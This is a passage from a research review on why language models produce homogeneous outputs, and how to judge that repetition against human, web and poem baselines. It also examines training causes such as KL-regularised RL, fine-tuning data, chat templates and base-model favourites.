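Suppose the items for a list of labels have an average cosine similarity of 0.8. Items from one template share some features anyway, so we can't judge whether 0.8 counts as collapse without knowing what else would score that high. Researchers have tried four comparisons: answers to unrelated prompts, answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, people's answers to the same prompts, and web pages on the same subjects. Depending on the comparison, the same models can look severely repetitive or only somewhat more repetitive than people.

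### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The dispute over baselines centres on *Artificial Hivemind*, which Jiang, Chai and colleagues first published in October 2025. They collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer and tested models on 100 of them. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered those 100 requests 50 times.

1. One model repeats itself. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to randomly paired requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.
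2. Different models resemble each other. Among all 1,250 answers to a request, the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if every model had its own way of answering. When the request was for a metaphor involving time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".
3. Drawing words differently doesn't solve the problem. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8. The original paper concluded that the remedy had to come from training.
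4. Automatic scorers are worse at judging equally good alternatives. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. Reward models and model judges agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

From this, the paper infers a long-term risk that people's thinking will become more uniform as they read the same outputs.

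The result about automatic scorers is weaker than it looks. Removing the best and worst answers leaves smaller differences in quality, so the correlation with human ratings would fall even if a judge were just as accurate as before. Height similarly predicts performance poorly among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

### The re-examination

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the paper's evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Their main objection is that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. A blurb for an invented religion has almost nothing in common with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air, so any writer who stays on topic will produce answers to the same prompt that are more alike than those two.

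A harder comparison uses pairs of original answers, drawn from 43 models, that respond to the same request with different ideas. To find these pairs, a clustering program grouped the embeddings of answers to 50 requests, and a language model labelled the main idea in 100 answers to each of 15 requests. Similarity was above 0.8 for 32% of the pairs from different clusters and 20% of the pairs with different labelled ideas. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

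Some of the effect remains under the harder comparison, where the original paper's same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But this doesn't establish whether models repeat ideas too often, because the comparison shows how an embedding model scores two different ideas, not how many pairs ought to differ. Human answers would also score above 0.8 more often than the different-idea pairs if some people had the same idea.

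Counting the ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers contained several metaphors. Among the 617 answers with only one, the river's share was 85.1%. In the original study's answers from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

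The answers have one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones, not two main clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues say the tail matters because a better prompt could draw on alternatives that the models already produce. That is a fair point about remedies, but the corrected description makes the repetition look worse. If 90.2% of answers use the river, two random answers will both use it 81% of the time, whereas with two equal clusters they would share an image half the time.

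Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because answers about it were among the least varied for the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human cliché about as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

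The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. A random draw of 50 answers would include about 22 of the 25 models, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that don't involve retraining. Rewording the prompt did raise the variety of the embeddings. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

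Jiang and colleagues show that models' answers are very similar by a standard measure, but not that they are more similar than people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the 0.8 threshold is a poor test and that the case for retraining was incomplete. They don't show, or claim to show, that models' answers are varied. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline and soften their conclusion about training.

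### People given the same prompts

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compares volunteers' answers with those of 23 open models to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts come from a collection of the volunteers' answers. The study used the same embedding model as the two earlier studies, so the three sets of similarity scores can be roughly compared, although the prompts differ.

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity |
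|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 |
| Same prompt, different ideas, written by models | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.81 to 0.86 |

The similarity between different people's answers to the same prompt is much closer to the similarity between different models' answers than to that between unrelated answers. Compared with unrelated answers, similarity is 0.64 higher between models and 0.55 higher between people. By this rough measure, about 85% of the apparent convergence between models also occurs among people. Still, 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than the people were, and all eight exceptions involved very small models that wrote incoherent text in some languages.

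The fairest comparison in the table is between different models and different people. A single model answering 50 times is more like one person answering 50 times, which can't be tested because the person would remember their earlier answers. Length doesn't seem to explain the results. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's answers and people's. However, some of the human variety may reflect uneven effort or skill. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than the models'.

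Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) studied plots in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, using 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. For each prompt they chose two popular human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have imitated the other. Ten models then wrote two stories each. A judge read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative.

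If authorship made no difference, a second story by the reference story's author would be rated closer to the reference than another author's story half the time. For most of the larger models, it was rated closer 80% to 90% of the time. When a human wrote the reference, the other human story was rated closer only 30.8% of the time, so the model's story was usually rated closer. These ratings come from embeddings of story summaries, a method that agreed with human judges 82% of the time. Human judges saw only 11 sets that paired a human reference with one human and one model story, and they chose the model's story as closer in 73% of their judgments.

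A human story usually resembles a model's story more than another human's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that this is because the leading models write something like an average story. If human stories were spread evenly around a circle, with all the models' stories at its centre, a given human story would be closer to a second, randomly chosen human story than to the centre in 33% of comparisons. The observed figure is 30.8%.

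The human figure of 30.8% depends on which models are in the comparison, so it isn't a natural level of similarity between human stories. In a separate analysis restricted to a model judge's most confident choices, the human figure was 6.8% against four leading models and 50% against three versions of a small one. The small model's stories also resembled each other, but they were less like anything people wrote.

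*Echoes in AI* (2025) also found more distinctive plots in human stories, using the same forum and plot summaries from Wikipedia. But its score reflects how rarely a plot element recurs in models' outputs, so it measures how much people's stories differ from models' stories, not how much people's stories differ from each other.

Evidence from teaching materials suggests that models exaggerate human habits. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher for six models' maths problems than for people's, and 27% to 50% higher for feedback on essays. Corrections made up 25% of the human comments but 56% of the models'. Forms of feedback that people seldom used, such as questions, were even rarer in the models' comments. If metaphors follow the same pattern, people already favour the river and models use it far too often.

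### Web pages on the same subjects

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models with web search in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, another version of their study of factual claims. They put 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, into 200 prompts written by real users, then compared the claims in the answers with those on the first 20 or 40 pages Google returned for each topic. Each topic corresponds to a label for generated items, and the study measures how varied the claims are within it.

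No model's claims were as diverse as those from the 40 web pages. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective number of claims of 2,621, which is 15.7% lower than the web's 3,110. The paper says GPT-5 is at least 18.6% less diverse, but that percentage is roughly how much higher the web figure is than GPT-5's. The true gap is probably larger than these figures show, because the web samples were too small to capture many of the rarer claims available online. The models' claims also differed more from the web's than from each other's.

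Comparing the models' answers with web pages is fair for someone who used to read several websites and now asks a chatbot, and it suggests a real loss of variety for that reader. The comparison is less suitable for judging how well a model responds to a prompt. The web authors chose what to write about democracy, while the models had to answer particular requests, so some of the difference may come from the task.

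### Poems on 248 subjects

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) is the closest study to the case of a long list of labels. It combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination. Sixteen models then each answered all the prompts, producing about 1.1 million poems. Because the prompts varied, any repetition is unlikely to come from the wording of a single template.

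Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other common words and phrases were specific to particular models. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Since each subject accounts for about one poem in 248, that opening must have appeared in poems on at least 42 subjects.

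The subjects still affected the wording, since poems with the same form and subject shared more words than randomly paired poems. A typical poem therefore seems to combine words that suit its label with stock words that the model uses everywhere. The stock words are strong evidence that the model recycles phrasing across labels, but only suggestive evidence that it recycles substance, because a poem about grief and a poem about bread can both mention light.

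Matthews and Hamilton also compared the models with 1,442 published human poems. The most common 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences in the models' poems, counting each word once per poem, and 25% in the human ones. For rhyming pairs, the shares were 31% to 50% for the models and 12% for the humans. But the human collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects. Large collections accumulate rare words, so their top 1% contains more words and tends to cover a larger share of the text. The gap is probably real but smaller than it appears here. A fairer test would compare samples of 1,442 poems from each model, matched for form and subject.

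Even the model with the fewest rhymes used 3,794 different words in rhyming pairs, which is why Matthews and Hamilton describe the models as lazy rather than incapable. As with the time metaphors, a few favourites dominate, followed by a long tail of rare choices. But that tail adds little to a short list. A rhyme that occurs in one poem in 10,000 would appear about seven times in 70,000 poems, roughly the number each model wrote, but has only a 1% chance of appearing in a set of 100.

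### Are newer models more alike?

Studies of successive releases seem to disagree about whether the problem is getting worse. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection once, and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. The average embedding distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the open-ended requests.

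In contrast, Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied factual claims in three of the four families they tested. Variety rose sharply with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, hardly changed in Qwen models, and fell in the largest Llama models. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models and found that the trend depended on the measure.

| Study | What it compares | Newer models |
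|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Single answers from different providers' models | More alike |
| Qiu and colleagues | Different models' answers to the same prompt | More alike as whole texts, less alike sentence by sentence |
| Qiu and colleagues | One model's repeated answers to the same prompt | More alike on most measures |
| Wright and colleagues | One model's claims across 200 prompts about a topic | More varied in three of four families |

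Patel and Wright can both be right, because each model's output could become more varied while all the models still converge on the same wide range of material.

Even the convergence between models depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues found that the distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0% when they compared embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence. On 90 pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, the ratings correlated more strongly with sentence matching (0.61) than with whole-answer embeddings (0.42). The sample is small, but this is a reason to be cautious about Patel and colleagues' result, which relies entirely on whole-answer embeddings. For the unusual uses, each embedding covers a complete list of ideas, so changes in the lists' length or layout could also affect the distances.

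The harder conflict is between Qiu and colleagues, who found more repetition within a model, and Wright and colleagues, who found less. A likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues used 200 different prompts for each topic. A model's answers can vary less within each prompt but still vary more overall, because they differ more from one prompt to another. Suppose an older model has 3 bits of variety within prompts and 1 bit from changing them, for a total of 4 bits. A newer model with 2 bits within prompts and 3 bits from changing them repeats itself more when the prompt stays the same, but has 5 bits in total.

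If this explanation is right, newer models respond more to what changes in the prompt, which would help people who work with lists of labels. Testing the explanation would require several answers to each of Wright and colleagues' prompts. Their result could also have a simpler cause, such as newer models including more detail when they answer factual questions.

### A fair baseline for a list of labels

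None of these comparisons quite fits a set in which every item has a different label. Items for "courage" and "thrift" should differ more than two answers to one prompt, but they share a template, so they should differ less than answers to unrelated prompts. A reasonable baseline is how often good items for those labels would share a topic. The set has collapsed to the extent that its items share topics more often than that.

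Comparing the total variety of human and model items on the same labels isn't enough to detect collapse. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with 800 model essays on the same topics. The average semantic distance was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The equal semantic distances don't show that the models had as many ideas as the people, because the differences between the essay questions would be enough to make the essays differ in meaning.

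A better test is to give people the same template and labels, then hide the labels and count how many pairs of items share a topic. In the earlier set of ten traits, eight items were about a faulty report, so 28 of the 45 pairs shared a topic. If ten people, each given one trait, produced only three such pairs, the model would be the likely cause of the similarity. If they produced 25, the template would be a more likely cause, perhaps because it mentioned an office.

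Which people to compare the model with depends on what it is replacing. Ten people who each write one item are similar to ten separate calls to a model, because nobody sees the other items. An examiner who writes a whole question bank has an advantage over separate calls, because they can remember earlier questions and avoid repeating them. But if the model is replacing one examiner, that examiner's question bank is still the relevant comparison. Question banks written before chatbots became common would also avoid the problem that spoiled Schaeffer and colleagues' human sample.

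When no human set is available, a scale that Qiu and colleagues devised for comparing models can be adapted. They calculate

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to a prompt, D_inter is the distance between different models' answers to it, and D_random is the distance between randomly chosen answers from the whole collection. N is 1 if switching models makes no difference, and 0 if it separates the answers as much as choosing them at random. For embeddings, the distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N was 0.905. The choice of D_random matters a great deal. If it were 0.30, closer to the distance between different ideas under one prompt, N would be only 0.62.

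For a list of labels, D_intra would be the distance between items for the same label, and D_inter the distance between items for different labels. To replace D_random, someone could write a dozen items from the template by hand, each on a topic that suits its label, and measure the distances between them. If the three distances were 0.15, 0.18 and 0.30, N would be 0.80, because changing the label adds only 0.03 to the distance between items, a fifth of the 0.15 added in the handwritten set. A dozen items give only a rough estimate, but they are much more relevant than thousands of answers to unrelated prompts.

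## Why trained models return to a few default topics

An item's topic depends on the label, but also on the template and on what the model learned in training about answering requests of that kind. If the template and training favour a default topic strongly enough, the model will often write about it even when the label clearly calls for a different one.

### Weighing the label against the template

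Suppose an item for "courage" can be about a rescue, which suits the label, or about the default topic, a mistake in a report. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a rescue are the product of two numbers:

odds given the template and the label = odds given the template alone × evidence from the label

As a made-up example, suppose the odds given the template alone are 1:20, meaning that without a particular label the model writes about a rescue once for every 20 times it writes about a faulty report. Suppose also that the evidence from the label is 30:1, meaning the word "courage" is 30 times as likely to go with a rescue as with a faulty report. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.5:1, so the model writes about a rescue 60% of the time. The other 40% of items are about the report, even though the label favours a rescue by 30 to 1.

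Post-training can shift these odds. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the aim is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a constant, β, times the *KL divergence*, Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where π(y) is the trained model's probability for output y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. At the optimum, R(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every output, where R(y) is the reward. If it weren't, moving a little probability from an output with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Rearranging gives the optimal probabilities:

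π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp[R(y)/β]

A difference in reward therefore multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(difference/β). If reports score 1 point higher than rescues and β is 0.5, the odds of a report rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The odds of a rescue fall from 1.5:1 to about 0.2:1, so its share drops from 60% to 17%.

The same reward has very different effects on different labels:

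| Evidence from the label | Own topic before training | Own topic after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 13% | 2% |
| 30:1 | 60% | 17% |
| 300:1 | 94% | 67% |
| 3,000:1 | 99% | 95% |

A model with a strong default topic can still stay on target when a label is nearly always about one thing, but it falls back on the default for a broad trait such as courage. This would explain sets like the invented one for ten traits, in which thrift and tact kept their own topics and most of the others didn't.

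Training can also strengthen the effect of labels on what the model writes. If a rescue earned 1 point more than a report when the label was "courage", its share would rise from 60% to 92%. The outcome depends on whether the reward favours items that suit their labels or items that resemble what the model usually writes. The reward could favour the second kind if raters prefer typical text.

### What KL-regularised training aims for

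GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that models often lose variety because of the training objective itself, not because of a fault in the optimization. When β is small, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so in practice only one kind of answer would be left.

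Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that equal rewards are common when the reward only checks whether an answer is correct. They could also occur with a list of labels. A grader who accepts any fluent item that mentions courage would give full marks to both the rescue and the report, and the default topic would keep its 40%.

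*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward causes the collapse, and that the KL penalty only works against it. The two papers' explanations conflict less than their titles suggest. Without any penalty, the best strategy in the courage example would be to write about reports every time, so the penalty is the only reason that rescues still make up even 17%. Strengthening the penalty preserves more variety, but it also preserves the reference model's favourite topics.

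The mathematics is sound, but it describes the optimum, and training usually stops before reaching it. It also doesn't show which topics will get the higher reward. To find out whether a particular default arose this way, researchers have to examine the data and how the model changed during training.

### Lighthouse keepers called Elias

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno tried to find the source of one default. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 5,000 stories each, using five close variants of the prompt "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations, such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories.

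"Lighthouse" was extremely common in the output of all four models, but most uses of the name "Mara" came from OpenAI's model and most uses of "Elara" came from Olmo, the Allen Institute's model.

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in a collection of contemporary novels and in Olmo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction from the web | Stories in post-training data |
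|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but far rarer than in the generated stories. Lighthouses are harder to explain, since they are only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels.

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful training methods. They speculate that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories and fall back on the safest stories, but they didn't test this.

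The 4% figure may understate how often such stories followed a request like "Write a story" in the post-training data. Much of the fiction there is about existing cartoons, games and Japanese media, presumably because users asked for it. The lighthouses were concentrated in the generic stories, which are a closer match for an open request, but they didn't dominate any group of stories.

The rising share from stage to stage suggests, but doesn't show, that DPO or reinforcement learning caused the model to favor these words. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the DPO data. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, there is no particular reason to expect DPO to make lighthouses more likely. Language models also wrote much of Olmo 3's post-training data, so some of these words may be in it because earlier models already overused them.

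None of the five prompts contained a label, so the study measures only the template's effect. It shows that a default can be very strong without a label in the prompt. It doesn't show how many of the lighthouses would still appear if the prompts asked for stories about thrift, courage and patience.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The Allen Institute also publishes intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so researchers can compare the model before and after each stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (April 2026), did this for three lines of the 7-billion-parameter model:

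- *Think* learns to reason before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models.
- *Instruct* answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- *RL-Zero* applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each model answered the same prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

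| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

The two main lines, Think and Instruct, end up with almost the same diversity. Nearly all of Think's loss occurs during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO removes little more. Because Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model, its second round of fine-tuning raises diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then removes much of that gain.

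Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, particularly the fact that Think had only two teachers. That is plausible, since a model that imitates two similar writers will sound like them. But the two lines also differ in other ways. For instance, Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning, and its fine-tuning began from a model that had already lost most of its variety. A cleaner test would train the same base model on equal amounts of data from two teachers and from ten.

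RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always destroy variety, but the model was weaker in other ways. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, while Think solved 93%. A model judge rated its stories no better than the base model's, but preferred those by Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's training didn't reward good stories, so we can't tell whether it would have kept its variety while learning to write them.

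Some of the variety lost in training consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with answers that a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among the correct answers only. Any loss that remained could not be explained by the removal of wrong answers. On instructions with formatting rules, 83% of the loss remained. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems, and less than 10% for another, where nearly all of the apparent loss came from eliminating mistakes.

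Stories have no correct answer, but an item that ignores its label is a kind of mistake. If half of a model's items for thrift are about faulty reports and training eliminates them, the remaining thrift items will vary less among themselves and differ more from items for other labels. Someone who measured variety by repeating the same prompt would see this improvement as a collapse in variety.

When the Think models had to answer without reasoning first, the diversity of their answers didn't recover, apart from small increases on a few tasks such as story writing. Accuracy fell on most tasks. The narrowing therefore seems to be part of what the models learned rather than an effect of the reasoning step.

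### Chat templates

Chat software wraps each message in a *chat template*, a set of markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The template is the same for every label, so it can only strengthen or weaken a label's effect indirectly. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun, An and colleagues compared prompts using the full template with prompts containing only the instruction. They tested five models on nine tasks, including story completion and everyday questions.

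The plain prompt produced more varied answers than the wrapped prompt in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, Llama-3-8B's average embedding distance was 0.19 with the wrapped prompt and 0.38 with the plain one. The wrapping also changed the topics. When the researchers requested a random news item 1,024 times, the plain prompt produced a mix including sport, health and politics, while the wrapped prompt produced mostly science stories.

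Replacing the usual chat markers with meaningless ones, or reducing them to the words "user" and "assistant", made only a modest difference. The layout of a conversation seems to be enough to produce the narrow style. Raising the temperature also added less variety with chat formatting than without it.

The models in these comparisons had been trained with the markers, so the results might only reflect a format the models had not been trained on. Yun and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the markers and one without. The version trained without them gave more varied answers on eight of the nine tasks and scored about the same on a test of following instructions (0.314 against 0.309). When they trained a model with the markers and removed them only at the point of use, the instruction-following score fell to 0.165.

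That last result matters when working from a list of labels, because a model that follows instructions half as well may write more varied items partly by ignoring more of the prompt. Yun and colleagues measured variety among answers to the same prompt. That measure could rise because the model wrote a wider range of good items for "courage" or because some items were no longer about courage.

### Favourites in the base model

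Post-training may only bring out defaults that the model already had. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (August 2026), Fortier, Chen and West tested this with metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. The metaphors taught the format "X is a Y" without using any of the images under study.

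After fine-tuning, the most common image for each subject, such as a river for time, still accounted for 39% of the model's metaphors on average. Adding one training example per subject that used this image raised the figure to 69%. When the added examples instead used implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich, the model never reproduced them, and the original images still accounted for 32%. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it.

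Their follow-up shows that this claim is too strong. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data, which is less than 1% of the examples. A small number of post-training stories could therefore plausibly establish a new default. The comparison with Olmo's lighthouses is loose, though, because the sandwich examples were identical answers to the exact prompt used in the test, and the model saw each one many times during training.

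The results from base models without fine-tuning are more persuasive. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The metaphors were more varied without that opening. So a few words that suggest a helpful assistant can have a similar effect to the markers in a chat template.

This doesn't prove that the favourites come from human writing, because recent base models may have learned from text that chatbots wrote. Fortier and colleagues suggest something like this for Qwen. Fine-tuning can also change which favourite is most common, as it did when Llama's top image for language changed from a bridge to a map.

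More importantly for lists of labels, the favourite comparisons mostly differed by subject. The fine-tuned Llama model favoured a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its answers varied little within each label but differed clearly between labels, which is nearly the opposite of collapse across labels. The study would be much better evidence about why labels fail if the base model had compared all five subjects to a river.

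### Is RLHF especially to blame?

OpenAI fine-tuned its older model text-davinci-002 on highly rated examples, without using RLHF. The model kept giving the same answers, such as 97 when asked for a random number. An influential online post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, connected this with RLHF before the training method was known, which is partly why people often blame RLHF for mode collapse.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the AI company Conjecture, tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The fixation on 97 disappeared. Across several prompts for random numbers, the base model's next-token entropy wasn't consistently higher than the trained models'. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, may preserve variety.

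The post acknowledges that its evidence was thin, since it came from a handful of prompts and mostly concerned one token at a time. A commenter objected that next-token entropy can fail to show when outputs share a topic. If every story ends in a wedding party, the model may still have many ways to word each sentence before it. The objection is a good one and applies directly to generated items.

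Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Supervised fine-tuning alone can remove most of a model's variety, as it did in Olmo's Think line, but preference training can also remove a lot. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made repeated summaries of the same post much more alike than supervised fine-tuning did. In Olmo's Instruct line, DPO reduced variety by 23 points.

Fortier and colleagues' measurements also point both ways. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests after every stage of training. These are the average similarities:

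| | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They take this to mean that convergence is already well established after supervised fine-tuning. That is fair for Olmo, but DPO played a bigger part in Tülu, another family of open models, where it raised the average similarity by about 0.09, roughly three times as much as in Olmo. How much each stage contributes therefore seems to depend on the model and its data.

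### Repeated prompts and varied labels

Most of these studies repeated one prompt and measured how much the answers differed, so they are good evidence about variety within a single label. There is much less evidence about what causes models to write near-duplicate items for different labels.

| Proposed cause | Repeated prompts | Varied labels or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Training that always favours one side | Shown for RLHF on summaries | Shown in controlled runs on choices between values |
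| Narrow fine-tuning data | Likely, from comparing two lines of Olmo 3 | Not tested |
| Chat templates | Shown | Not tested |
| Favourites in the base model | Shown for metaphors | Five subjects mostly kept different favourites |
| A reward for one style that spreads | – | Shown for a recurring image, not for whole topics |

In experiments on agents, Wang, Gui and colleagues showed that uninformative rewards can make a model's reasoning stop depending on its input, though the input was a puzzle rather than a label.

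In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide the best causal evidence. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two options express opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. During training, they tested which option the model chose by default and whether it could still choose either one when prompted to.

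All three models initially followed both instructions well. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side by default and became worse at following instructions to take the other side. When they failed to follow an instruction, they gave the trained side's answer regardless of which side the prompt requested. This is a two-label case of collapse across labels. It also happened with questions about work and family, even though the training data excluded them.

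Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all had this effect. With DPO and RLHF, the effect was stronger when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker, as the odds illustration would predict. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value in the paper means a weaker penalty.) When the models answered in their own words, they took longer to lose the ability to argue for the other side, but eventually lost much of it too.

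Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models still understood the instructions they failed to follow. They showed a model a description of one side and asked which answer matched it. On most of the questions where instructions had failed, the model could also no longer identify the matching answer. Further training on these matching questions alone restored much of the ability to follow instructions but left the default mostly unchanged.

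This complicates the odds illustration, which assumes that training changes only how strongly the model favors the default. Training may also weaken the evidence from the label. If that evidence fell from 30:1 to 3:1 while the reward made reports 7.4 times more likely, the rescue's share would drop to 2% instead of 17%. But a model can apparently keep a strong default and still respond well to labels, provided it can identify which items fit them.

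The experiment was deliberately extreme. The main training data favoured the same side in every question, and nothing in it rewarded the model for following an instruction to do otherwise. Commercial post-training includes many examples of following instructions, which should make models somewhat less likely to ignore labels. The study shows that one-sided training can make a model ignore labels, but it does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

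OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar habit in the company's commercial models, which had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

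The reward applied only when the prompt included the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. We would expect this from the illustration if a reward multiplies the odds of an output by a similar factor in every context. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins in the data for fine-tuning a later model, GPT-5.5, and explains that reusing a model's own outputs as training data can reinforce a habit.

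The goblins are good evidence that a preference learned under one kind of prompt can spread to others. But a goblin metaphor can appear in an answer about anything, such as tax law, without changing the topic, so the case is closer to the stock words in models' poems than to ten scenarios about the same report.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, gave ten open models different personas and asked them which colours they associated with various words. Their measure separates variation between individuals from variation within each individual's answers, so it can distinguish a mixed population from one in which everybody is equally erratic. On this task, no model produced a population nearly as mixed as the human one. Versions with preference training were usually no more mixed than their counterparts without it, although some Gemma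 models were exceptions when the researchers varied the temperature.

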